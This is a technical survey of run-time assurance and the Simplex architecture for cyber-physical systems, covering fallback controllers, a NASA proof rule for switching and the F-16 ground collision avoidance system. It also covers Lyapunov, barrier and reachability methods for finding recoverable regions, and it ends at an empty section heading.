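# Verifying the fallback controller separately from the advanced controller in run-time assurance

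## Advanced controllers, reversionary controllers and the switch between them

In run-time assurance (RTA), a monitor watches a machine while it operates and intervenes before the machine violates a stated safety condition. Engineers use RTA when the best-performing controller is too complicated, or changes too often, to verify beforehand. They leave that controller in charge most of the time and keep a simpler, trusted one ready to take over. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists applications in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, spacecraft collision avoidance and propulsion.

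The Simplex architecture is the form of RTA with two complete controllers and a switch between them. It is attractive for both economic and technical reasons, because if the trusted controller and the switch are good enough, engineers can argue that the whole machine is safe without examining the complicated controller.

### The parts, and the path of a command

The plant is the physical system under control, such as a car, an aircraft or a chemical reactor, together with the laws by which it moves or reacts. Its state is the list of numbers needed to predict what it will do next, such as position, speed, attitude or temperature. Sensors measure the state, a controller computes a command from it, and actuators (brakes, control surfaces, valves) carry out the command.

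A Simplex system adds a decision module between the controller and the actuators of an ordinary control loop. The advanced controller (AC) computes the command that would best serve the mission, and the reversionary controller (RC), the trusted fallback, has its own command for the same state. The decision module evaluates a switch condition, M, on the measured state. It sends the AC's command to the actuators while M is true and the RC's command once M is false. The plant moves, the sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats. The sampling interval, τ, is the longest time that can pass between consecutive evaluations of M.

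Hobbs and colleagues describe the same arrangement as a function that takes the state x and a desired input and returns an actual input. The function must first keep the plant safe and, subject to that, keep the actual input as close as possible to the desired one. A Simplex switch meets the second requirement crudely, because it passes on either all of the AC's command or none of it. Active set invariance filters, a different family of designs, change the command only as far as safety requires.

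That function does not depend on how the desired input was produced, so the AC may be a neural network, an optimiser or a person, and its owners can replace it without redoing the safety analysis of the switch and the RC. The RC has a narrow job and need not finish the journey or save fuel. A car's RC might only brake, which makes it much easier to analyse than a controller that has to drive well.

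Papers use different names for the two controllers. The AC is often called the "primary" or "high-performance" controller, and the RC the "baseline", "backup" or "safety" controller. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), which grew out of work on flight control, uses the term "reversionary controller".

### Why "safe now" is not enough

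A car one metre from a wall and heading for it at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) has not yet violated the safety property "the car never touches the wall", but no driver or computer can now prevent the crash. A monitor that tested only for contact would report no violation. With brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, the car needs 25 metres to stop (the square of the speed, divided by twice the deceleration). To stop within one metre, it would have to be moving at 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h) or less.

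A monitor therefore has to work with several sets of states, one inside another.

The largest set is the safe set, which contains every state that satisfies the safety property S at the present moment. For the car, that is every combination of speed and distance in which the distance to the wall is greater than zero. Designers usually write S as one or more inequalities on the state. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft, so the distance between them minus 30 must never be negative. A wingman at 31 metres satisfies this inequality but may be closing too fast to turn away in time. Hobbs and colleagues call this set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for a smaller one.

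The recoverable region consists of the states in the safe set from which the RC, if it took over now, would keep S true from then on. For the car with the RC that only brakes, these are the states in which the distance to the wall exceeds the stopping distance. The region is forward invariant under the RC, meaning that once the RC is in control and the plant is in the region, the plant never leaves it. This is because each state along a successful recovery is itself a state from which recovery succeeds.

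The recoverable region depends on both the RC and the plant. If the same car has an RC that brakes half as hard, the distance it needs to stop from 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres. An RC that can also swerve can recover from some states where braking alone would fail. An RC's recoverable region can at best equal the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which at least one physically possible controller could keep the plant safe for ever. It is usually smaller, because designers choose fallbacks that they can analyse, and those are seldom the ones that recover from the most states.

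The region in which the AC may run is even smaller than the recoverable region. If the decision module let the AC drive up to the edge of the recoverable region, the plant could cross the edge between two checks. At 20 metres per second, with a check every tenth of a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, and more if the AC is accelerating. So M has to turn false no later than 27 metres from the wall, although braking alone would need only 25. The extra distance allows the decision module to work without relying on any assumption about what the AC will do before the next check.

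One formula describes the edge of the recoverable region for a car and a wall, but no such formula exists for an aircraft over mountains, and designers may have no way to write the region down at all. For such cases, Hobbs and colleagues describe a method in which the computer calculates the path the plant would follow from its current state under a fixed backup manoeuvre. It then tests whether that path stays within the constraints and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe. The computer has to test only one state at a time rather than describe the whole region, but it must finish each test quickly.

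All of this reduces performance. A conservative RC or a slow decision module shrinks the region in which the AC may run, so the machine's owners lose some of the benefit they bought the AC for.

### From factory upgrades to learned controllers

Simplex began as an answer to a maintenance problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), written at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, described factories that had stopped improving because nobody dared to change the control software. In one anecdote, a research department had found a way to raise yield and quality and had shown it on a pilot plant. It required only a small software change, but the line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the original code had left and the last attempt to modify it had halted the process and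 cost thousands of dollars.

At the time, engineers usually protected against computer failure by running copies of the same program on several computers and using the output that the majority produced. This protects against a broken computer but not against design errors, because every copy contains the same ones. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues called the upgrade paradox. If engineers install a new program on a minority of the machines, the old ones outvote it and the upgrade has no effect, however good it is. If they install it on a majority and it has a bug, the system fails.

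They solved this by dropping the requirement that redundant controllers agree. Two controllers may give quite different commands so long as both keep the plant within its requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. An old, dependable controller can then back up a new one without voting on its commands. They judged the new controller by the plant's states and ignored the program's internal states. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between, and defined the safety margin as the shortest distance from the operational states to the mishap states. They illustrated this margin with the distance to the edge of a cliff. If the margin counts position alone, it is incomplete, as the example of the car and the wall shows, because how much distance is enough depends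 on the speed and on what the fallback can do about it.

Three years later, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in making semiconductors, and examined the control problems that arise from installing new software while the process is running. Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", gave the idea its best-known form. Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, interpreted it as a general method for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

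The lecture slides *Using simplicity to control complexity* describe Sha's version as two subsystems running side by side. The high-assurance subsystem uses well-understood classical controllers, which its designers tune for the largest possible region of stability at the expense of performance. The high-performance subsystem can use more advanced methods, but according to the slides it must meet the same rigorous standard. Hobbs and colleagues likewise present RTA as an addition to some confidence in the primary controller, not a replacement for it. The stronger reading, that the AC needs no verification for the safety property in question, is a logical claim that can be correct even where good engineering practice requires more.

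A similar design emerged in aviation as "run time assurance", the name still used today. According to Clark and colleagues, Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed the original concept for advanced flight control, and by 2002 it was already considered a key technology for certifying systems during operation. The motive had shifted from supporting upgrades to using software that nobody could test exhaustively, because it adapted as it ran or faced a practically unlimited number of situations.

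Learned controllers fit that description well. Researchers have proved safety properties of some neural-network controllers, but Hobbs and colleagues judged in 2022 that the networks' complexity often rules out rigorous guarantees, and they saw RTA as another way to assure safety. A related technique, shielding, applies a protective mechanism to a reinforcement-learning system while it is still learning by trial and error. Learned controllers have since moved beyond simulation. AIAA's *Lockheed Martin Achieves AI-Powered Fighter Intercepts in Historic Flight Tests* (2026) describes an AI agent that used targeting data from an onboard sensor to fly several intercepts against a live target in the X-62A, an experimental fighter.

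### A fallback in service: the F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The clearest working example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has no learned component and has flown on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA developed it to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness, losing track of which way is up, or fixating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

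Here the AC is the pilot, the plant is the aircraft, and the safety property is that the aircraft does not hit the ground. The decision module's algorithms combine the aircraft's navigation data, a model of its performance and an onboard digital terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. The RC is one fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. The system commands this manoeuvre at the last moment that still avoids impact, so the pilot can fly low and manoeuvre hard until then. In terms of the car-and-wall example, the region in which the AC may run is nearly as large as the recoverable region.

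Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover as the student's aircraft passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At the dive's average rate of descent, it would have fallen 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself. Air Combat Command counted this as the system's fourth save.

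NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported Israel's purchase of the system on 2 December 2026. The most recent count of pilots and aircraft saved comes from the manufacturer. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of the company's Israeli branch, who credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. An undated page from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives a slightly lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

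These counts are good evidence that the fallback and its trigger work on real aircraft, but they include only successes, and a proof of safety would have to cover every case. AFRL itself claims that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths of this kind, not all of them. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Even if each fly-up were an independent and typical trial, that record would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 560.

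The example also has two features that the four-part picture omits. The pilot, who is the AC here, can override the decision module, and an analysis of the fallback alone does not cover what happens then. Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. After a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS crashed in January 2026, a former F-16 instructor warned in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) against blaming the crash on its absence, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and would not have acted if that computer had failed.

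Nobody could have verified the student pilot. The engineers relied on a terrain map, a rule for when to begin the manoeuvre, and knowledge of how the F-16 responds to a roll and a pull. They used no facts about the student, and would have needed none about a neural network if one had been flying. For any system of this kind, the question is therefore which statements about the separate parts (the RC, the switch condition, the timing and the plant) together suffice to prove that the whole system stays safe.

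## How one proof about the whole system becomes three proofs about its parts

Three statements are enough to prove the whole system safe: one about the state in which the system starts, one about the AC while the monitor is checking it, and one about the RC. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center, turns this into a rule of inference and proves the rule in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The rule covers any AC, RC and plant that its notation can describe. An engineer who proves the three statements for a particular machine needs no further proof that the combined system is safe.

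### A notation for machines that move and compute

A car's state changes smoothly while the car rolls and abruptly when a computer resets a value. A hybrid program is a formula that describes both kinds of change, and differential dynamic logic is a set of rules for proving things about such programs. In *Embedding Differential Dynamic Logic in PVS*, Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) built this logic into PVS, a general-purpose theorem prover, and called the result Plaidypvs. They defined what it means for a program to run from one state to another and proved each rule of the logic from that definition. Working in PVS also let them prove statements about whole classes of hybrid programs, which stand-alone tools for the logic, such as KeYmaera X, cannot do. The rule for run-time assurance is such a statement, because α and β can stand for any programs.

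The rule needs five pieces of notation:

- ?M is a test. If M is true, the run continues and the state stays as it was. If M is false, the run is void, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- a; b is a sequence, in which a runs first and then b.
- a ∪ b is a choice. Either program may run, so a proof has to cover both.
- a∗ is a repetition. The program a runs any finite number of times, possibly zero.
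- [a]P means that all runs of a end in a state where P is true.

The last of these concerns only end states. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, give reasoning about end states as the logic's original purpose. Safety, however, concerns every moment of a run. The difference usually does no harm, because a hybrid program may stop a continuous motion after any length of time, so every moment of the motion is the end of some shorter run. It does matter if a model contains the instruction "brake for exactly one second". No run of that program ends after half a second, so a car could touch the wall and roll back within the second, and [a]S would still be true. Slagel and colleagues plan to extend their framework with a version of the logic that covers the whole run.

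### The system as one formula

In this notation, the Simplex system is

((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))∗

where ¬M means "M is false". The symbol α stands for the plant with the AC in charge, so it contains the laws of motion as well as the AC's commands. In the same way, β stands for the plant with the RC in charge.

The expression m(α) is the monitored version of α. If α is a set of differential equations, written x′ = ℓ, then

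m(α) = (?M; t := 0; (x′ = ℓ, t′ = 1 & t ≤ τ))∗

This formula describes the decision module's routine, which tests M, sets a stopwatch t to zero, and lets the plant move under the AC while the stopwatch runs. The condition after the & sign must hold throughout the motion, so the motion lasts at most τ. The routine then repeats if M is still true. The motion may also stop before τ, so the formula covers systems that check M more often than required.

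This is inside a choice between two branches that begin with opposite tests. Exactly one test succeeds in any state, so the choice works as "if M, run the monitored AC; otherwise, run the RC". The outer star repeats all of this.

The program does not record which controller was last in charge, and the value of M alone determines the branch on each pass. The formula puts no limit on how long β runs. If a run of β stops in a state where M is true, the next pass starts the AC again. The formula does not force this return, and the group has separate rules for systems that must switch back.

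### The three premises

The symbol Γ stands for whatever the engineer assumes about the starting state, for example that the car is at rest. The turnstile, ⊢, means that the right side is true in every state where everything on the left is true. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

| Premise | In symbols | In words | Controller involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Γ ⊢ S ∧ (M ∨ G) | The system starts in a safe state in which M or G is true. | Neither |
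| 2 | S, M ⊢ [m(α)](S ∧ (M ∨ G)) | From a safe state in which M is true, every monitored run of the AC ends in a safe state in which M or G is true. | AC |
| 3 | G ⊢ [β∗]S | From a state in which G is true, any number of runs of the RC ends in a safe state. | RC |

The conclusion is Γ ⊢ [((?M; m(α)) ∪ (?¬M; β))∗]S. In other words, if the system starts as assumed, every run of it ends in a safe state. (Premise 2 appears here with a correction to the public drafts, for reasons given below.)

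The engineer chooses G, the carry-over condition. "M or G" means "if M is false, then G is true", so premise 2 guarantees that whenever the AC has to give up control, it leaves the plant in a state that the RC can handle. In simpler terms, the monitored AC "always ends in a state where the vehicle can recover", according to the slides for the group's second paper, *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems, or drones), by Slagel, White and colleagues (2024).

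The premises require the RC to keep the plant safe by itself for as long as it runs, but they require the AC only to avoid compromising safety within one sampling interval after a successful check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex.

### Why the premises are enough

The system is a loop, and the standard way to prove something about a loop is to find an invariant, here called J. The three steps of the proof show that J is true at the start, that if J is true before a pass of the loop it is true afterwards, and that S is true wherever J is true. The system is therefore safe after any number of passes.

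The invariant often has to contain more than the property being proved. In one of Slagel, Muñoz and colleagues' examples, an aircraft flies a quarter of a circle and then straight on. To prove that it stays on this path, they use the invariant "on the path, and with the coordinate y never negative". Without the second part, the equation of the circle would also allow a point on the opposite side.

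For the Simplex system, S is too weak to serve as J. The speeding car one metre from the wall satisfies S, but it can hit the wall within one pass of the loop.

The condition in premises 1 and 2, S ∧ (M ∨ G), fails because the RC need not keep G true. In Slagel and colleagues' example, a vehicle starts at rest and must stop before a limit, and G requires it to be in the first half of the distance and below a certain speed. With the previous section's brakes and a limit 50 metres from the start, G becomes "within the first 25 metres and no faster than 20 metres per second". Suppose the RC takes over at exactly 25 metres and 20 metres per second. One second later the vehicle is at 41 metres, travelling at 12 metres per second. G is now false. M must be false too, because the vehicle needs all of the remaining 9 metres to stop. The vehicle is still safe, since the RC is already braking and will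 bring it to rest at the limit.

What remains true during the braking is that the RC, if it continues, will keep the car safe. In symbols this is [β∗]S, and the states that satisfy it form the recoverable region. The following invariant therefore works:

J = (S ∧ M) ∨ [β∗]S

By premise 1, S is true at the start, and so is M or G. If M is true, the left half of J is true. If G is true, premise 3 implies [β∗]S, which is the right half of J.

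Now suppose that J is true and the system takes the AC's branch. The test has just succeeded, so M is true. S is also true, because it follows directly from the left half of J, and it follows from the right half because zero runs of β leave the state unchanged. Premise 2 therefore applies, and the monitored run ends with S true and either M or G true. If M is true, the left half of J holds again, and if G is true, the right half holds by premise 3.

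If the system takes the RC's branch instead, M is false, so the left half of J was false and the right half must have been true. The RC then runs once. Any further runs, counted together with this one, are still some number of runs from the same starting point, so they keep S true too. The right half of J therefore still holds after the run.

Finally, J implies S, since the left half contains S and the right half includes the case of zero runs.

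The argument also covers a system that returns control to the AC. If M becomes true while the RC is in control, then [β∗]S and M are both true, and the step for the AC's branch covers that case.

### A correction to premise 2

In the public drafts, premise 2 has only S on its left side:

S ⊢ [m(α)](S ∧ (M ∨ G))

The line is the same in Slagel and colleagues' first paper, the slides for their June 2024 talk, their paper on drones and the slides for that paper. Read literally, it makes the rule useless for almost every vehicle.

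The problem comes from the star in m(α), which allows the repetition to run zero times and end in the state where it began. If every run of m(α) ends with M or G true, then M or G must already be true at the beginning. The premise as printed therefore requires every safe state to satisfy M or G, including states the system will never enter.

The car one metre from its limit at 20 metres per second is in a safe state, so M or G would have to be true. G cannot be true, because premise 3 would then imply that the brakes can stop the car within a metre, when they need 25. So M would have to be true, which allows the AC to keep control, yet even with full braking the car crosses the limit after about a twentieth of a second. More frequent checks would not help, because the same reasoning makes M true in every safe state between here and the limit, so each check succeeds and the AC stays in charge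 until the car has crossed. No choice of M and G therefore satisfies the premise.

Drones have the same problem. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, a fixed-wing aircraft must stay inside a circular airspace. The AC flies it within an inner circle, and the RC turns it back when it enters the surrounding ring. An aircraft heading outwards at the outer edge of the ring is still inside the airspace, but it will leave because it cannot turn on the spot. The printed premise can hold only if the RC can rescue the plant from practically every safe state, for example if the plant is a slow conveyor belt that stops as soon as its motor does.

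The rule is still sound despite the error, because a premise that is too strong cannot make an unsafe system provable. But the error does prevent engineers from proving that some safe systems are safe, even in a trivial case. If M is always false, the AC never runs and the system consists of the RC alone. This system is safe if it starts in a state where G is true, but the printed premise cannot be met unless G is true in every safe state.

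One fix is to add M on the left, as in the table above. This is enough because the proof uses premise 2 only once, immediately after the test of M has succeeded. If the loop then repeats zero times, S and M are still true at the end because they were true at the start. Another fix is to keep only S on the left and require the monitored loop to run at least once. When α is a set of differential equations, the two fixes are equivalent, because any run with at least one repetition begins by testing M.

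The statement that the theorem prover checked was probably already correct. Slagel and colleagues report that they proved all three premises for their braking example in Plaidypvs, but premise 2 as printed is false when the vehicle is standing still exactly on the limit. G is false in that state because the vehicle has used more than half the distance. If M is also false, the premise fails with zero repetitions, and if M is true, the AC can accelerate the vehicle over the limit. A sound prover would have rejected the printed version, so it most likely omits an assumption that the checked version contains. The drafts contain other slips, such as a misplaced negation in the drone paper's explanation of "M or G".

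### What M and G do

The proof about the RC does not mention the AC, the switch condition or the sampling interval. A specialist in braking can prove premise 3 without knowing what will drive the car the rest of the time. But the specialist must prove it from G, and premise 3 is false if G is so broad that it includes states from which the RC fails. If G is too narrow, the AC can leave the plant in a state where neither M nor G is true, which makes premise 2 false. The engineer can then repair premise 2 by making M stricter, but the system will switch away from the AC earlier.

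The choice of M and G determines which premises are hard to prove. If G is never true, premise 3 holds automatically, but the AC must then keep both S and M true forever by itself, so it has to be verified completely. If G is the whole recoverable region, premise 3 again holds automatically, because that region is defined as where the RC keeps the plant safe. All the difficulty is then in premise 2, which requires working out what the region is. In practice, engineers look for a simpler condition that holds only inside the recoverable region, such as the speed and distance limits in the braking example.

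M and G also have different uses. The decision module evaluates M many times a second, so M must be quick to compute and depend only on quantities the sensors can measure. G appears only in the proofs, so the vehicle's computers never have to evaluate it.

An earlier theorem has no separate carry-over condition. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proved it for *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots that they tried out on a surveillance drone. Under the theorem, a Simplex system stays safe if its parts meet a short list of conditions. One is that the safe controller must keep the robot inside the safe set from every state in that set. An engineer therefore cannot use "the distance to the wall is greater than zero" as the safe set, and has to choose a set from which recovery is always possible. In the NASA rule, S can remain the plain requirement that a customer or regulator would recognise,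 and G carries the information about recovery.

SOTER's condition on the AC supports the correction to premise 2. It applies only when the robot starts in a smaller set that Desai and colleagues call "safer", rather than in any safe state. From there, the robot must stay in the safe set for two checking periods whatever any controller does. Their proof needs the full set of commands that the AC could issue, but no facts about its code. The NASA rule also requires someone to describe what the AC might do, because premise 2 contains α, but the description can be as loose as "any acceleration up to A".

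The division into premises also shows how much work a change to the machine causes:

- If the owners install a new AC that stays within the loose description, all three proofs stand.
- If they fit a slower monitor, they have to prove premise 2 again, perhaps with a stricter M.
- If they replace the RC, they have to prove premise 3 again, and premise 2 as well if the new RC needs a different G.
- If they load the vehicle more heavily, so that it brakes less well, they have to check both premises, because α and β both contain the plant.

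### The model and the machine

In their abstract, Slagel and colleagues describe the safety of a system built in their framework as "guaranteed by construction". The guarantee applies to a hybrid program, and the vehicle is safe only to the extent that it behaves like that program. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying run-time assurance in industry.

For example, because of the condition t ≤ τ in the formula for m(α), the proof covers only runs in which every check happens on time. If a real computer stalls for twice the sampling interval, the proof no longer applies to the vehicle's motion. The formula also assumes that the test ?M uses the true state of the plant, although a real decision module has only measurements, and that switching between controllers takes no time.

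Conditions after the & sign can also make a valid proof worthless. In differential dynamic logic, one rule lets us conclude that P holds after a motion if the condition on that motion implies P. If an engineer models the RC as "brake, & the car is short of the wall", premise 3 follows for any brakes, because the model contains no motion that reaches the wall. The theorem prover will accept this proof, and only a person who compares the model with the car will notice the mistake.

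Even with a faithful model, a programmer still has to write the monitor and the RC as software, which rounds numbers that are exact in the model. VeriPhy, a tool described in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint-Following in Ground Robots* (2019), covers part of the gap between the model and the software. It compiles the monitor's conditions and the fallback program into machine code, accounts for rounding, and produces a chain of machine-checked proofs that connects the model to the code.

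*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies a similar combination of proof and monitoring to Autoware, an open-source package for self-driving vehicles. Its authors wanted to reuse an existing KeYmaera X proof about a vehicle model, but recent releases of KeYmaera X had dropped several commands that the proof used, so they had to prove the properties from scratch.

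Engineers can save some of this effort by leaving quantities such as delays and tolerances as symbols in the model. One proof then covers all their permitted values, and engineers can often reuse it for a new vehicle by changing only the numbers, provided the model with those numbers still describes how the vehicle moves.

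## Proving the reversionary controller safe on its own

To prove premise 3 of the NASA rule (from every state in G, the RC keeps the plant safe), an engineer needs the RC's control law, the plant's laws of motion, a description of the disturbances that may act on the plant (gusts, slopes, slippery patches), and G. The proof would be the same whether a neural network, a person or nothing controlled the plant before the handover.

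The AC still determines which state in G the plant is in at handover, so the proof has to cover all of G, including states that no sensible driver would produce. The proof must also account for anything the AC can use up. For example, an AC might brake hard all the way down a mountain and hand over a car with hot brakes. A proof that assumes the car can decelerate at 8 m/s² at any brake temperature does not cover that car. The engineer must either add brake temperature to the state and limit it in G, or prove the RC safe with the weakest brakes the AC could leave.

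### Why this proof is easier

Because the RC has such a narrow job, its proof can be short. In one of Slagel and colleagues' examples, a drone follows another along a line and must stay more than a distance D behind it. The AC may fly the follower in any way within its speed limits. The RC only slows it, with deceleration A, to a speed V_min, and the leader never flies slower than that. While the follower slows from speed v, it gains at most (v − V_min)²/2A on the leader, so every gap larger than D plus this amount is recoverable. If the follower flies at 20 metres per second, V_min is 10 and A is 5, the extra amount is 10 metres. One line of algebra therefore describes a suitable G. (The G in the paper compares a position with a time and leaves out the leader's position, which is presumably another slip.)

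Designers can also choose an RC because it is easy to analyse. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a delivery robot whose RC steers along an arc towards a point further ahead on the path. In the standard version of this method, the speed and the distance to that point depend on each other. Jäger and colleagues removed this circular dependence because it would have inflated the error bounds in their proof. Such a change would be unacceptable in an AC if it made the AC drive worse.

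The fallback controller is still difficult to verify, even if it is easier to verify than the advanced controller. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, point out that the original work on Simplex and many recent papers assume a verified fallback and a correct switch. They attribute this to the difficulty of proving safety for unlimited time, which some verification methods cannot do because their errors accumulate.

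### Three ways to find a recoverable region

Most methods for finding a region that provably lies inside the recoverable region use a Lyapunov function, a barrier certificate or reachability analysis.

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, much like an energy. It is zero at the state the RC steers towards, positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion under the RC:

V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0 for x ≠ 0

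The plant can then never leave a region of the form V(x) ≤ c, as long as the second inequality holds throughout that region. If the region also lies inside the safe set, it is recoverable. For example, if a quantity x changes at the rate −x + x³ under the RC, then V = x² falls everywhere between −1 and 1 except at zero, so any smaller interval centred on zero is a valid region.

For a linear system, where the rate of change is a matrix A times the state, engineers usually try V = xᵀPx. They choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. The regions are then ellipsoids, and a computer can check whether a state is inside one with a few multiplications. But an ellipsoid fits poorly inside the box formed by separate limits on speed, angle and other variables. The largest ellipse inside a rectangle covers 79 percent of it. The figure falls to 31 percent in four dimensions and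 0.03 percent in twelve, the number of state variables in a common drone model.

A barrier certificate B only has to separate the states that the plant can reach from the unsafe ones:

B(x) > 0 in every unsafe state, and dB/dt ≤ 0 wherever B(x) ≤ 0

A plant that starts with B at or below zero therefore stays there. For a braking car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and deceleration b, B = v²/(2b) − d is the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. Braking reduces both distances at the same rate, so B stays constant, and a car that starts with B below zero stops short of the wall. Unlike a Lyapunov function, a barrier does not require the car to approach any particular state. The two methods overlap because V − c is a barrier whenever V ≤ c is a region of the kind described above.

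Reachability analysis uses no such function. A program computes the states that the RC can bring about from a starting set, rounding outwards so that it misses none. A region R is recoverable if it contains no unsafe state and

Reach(R) ⊆ R

In an example from Maderbacher and colleagues, a number x rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each control cycle and must stay between −3 and 8. The reversionary controller commands "down" when x is above 0 and below 5, and "up" when x is above −5 and at most 0. If x starts between 0 and 1, it stays between −1 and 2, so the interval from 0 to 1 is recoverable.

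A computation that covers the next five seconds proves safety only for that time. To prove safety beyond it, the program must show that every new state lies in a set it has already covered, or that the plant has entered a region already known to be safe. Rounding outwards can prevent this because it enlarges the computed set. If a program turns a square by 45 degrees and draws an upright square around the result, the side grows by a factor of 1.41, and after eight such steps it is 16 times as long. Engineers call this growth the wrapping effect. Taylor models reduce it by describing the set with a curved polynomial shape and a small error interval, but they take longer to compute.

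### Recovery by a deadline

A proof that the plant will eventually return to normal operation is of limited use if "eventually" takes an hour. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, design the RC and its ellipsoid together so that the plant returns to the AC's normal operating region within a set time. They require V to fall by at least a fraction α at each sample:

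V(next state) ≤ (1 − α) V(present state)

The deadline determines the minimum α. Let R be the distance from the equilibrium to the farthest safe state, r the distance to the nearest edge of the normal operating region, and k the number of samples before the deadline. Then α must be at least 1 − (r/R)^(2/k). If r is a quarter of R and the deadline allows 50 samples, V must fall by at least about 5.4 percent per sample. A convex optimiser then searches for the control law with the largest ellipsoid inside the safety limits. The search took about 0.43 seconds on an ordinary processor.

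Adhikary and Dey tried this in simulation on aircraft pitch control and an inverted pendulum. For the aircraft, they found usable controllers at five sampling periods (20 to 120 milliseconds) with a 1-second deadline, and at nine (20 to 300 milliseconds) with a 2.5-second deadline. For the pendulum, they found usable controllers at three sampling periods with a 2-second deadline and at eight with a 2.5-second deadline. With a 1-second deadline, the pendulum's regions were too small to use. Requiring faster recovery therefore shrinks the region in which the AC can operate.

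Using an ellipsoid also excludes many permitted states. The aircraft's angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) may range from −0.12 to 0.36 radians. An ellipsoid centred on zero cannot extend past 0.12 in either direction, so it excludes half of that range. With the 31 percent limit for four dimensions, a single ellipsoid covers at most about 15 percent of the states within the aircraft's four limits.

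The proof has two gaps. First, the formula for α is correct only if the ellipsoid is a sphere. If the ellipsoid is three times as long as it is wide, V can fall by the required amount while the plant is still up to three times as far from equilibrium as allowed at the deadline. Adhikary and Dey start from a definition of stability that includes a factor for this, but they drop it in their derivation. The simulated aircraft and pendulums all recovered in time nonetheless. The second gap affects safety itself, because the conditions apply only at the samples. Samples can be up to 300 milliseconds apart, so someone still has to show that the aircraft does not leave the region and come back between them.

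### A region for the path ahead

A single region for all conditions has to work in the worst of them. Jäger and colleagues studied a robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Its ability to return depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow bands and computed a region for each.

They first used contraction analysis to find an ellipsoid around the path within which the RC is stable at every curvature. Contraction analysis is related to the Lyapunov method and checks whether neighbouring motions converge. They then divided the remaining states into cells and used Taylor models to follow each cell for up to 3.5 seconds. They accepted a cell if the robot stayed within 1 metre of the path throughout and reached the ellipsoid. Otherwise, they split the cell and tried again, up to a depth of ten. Checking one version of the RC took about 100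 minutes on a laptop, so checking the 24 versions they compared one after another would take about 40 hours.

While the robot drives, the decision module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and uses only the states that are in the region for every one of them. Because the hard computation was done beforehand, a decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

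This does not prove that the robot will recover when the curvature changes on the way back to the path, although Jäger and colleagues claim it does. From a state in both the left-bend and right-bend regions, the RC may bring the robot back during a left bend by a route that leaves the right-bend region. If the path bends right while the robot is outside that region, neither proof covers it. A proof for changing curvature would have to show that the robot stays inside both regions, or follow each cell through every possible sequence of bends. The simulations give some reassurance, because their paths changed curvature every 1 to 4 metres and the robot stayed within 0.99 metres of the path in all 4,000 runs.

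### Extending the region during operation

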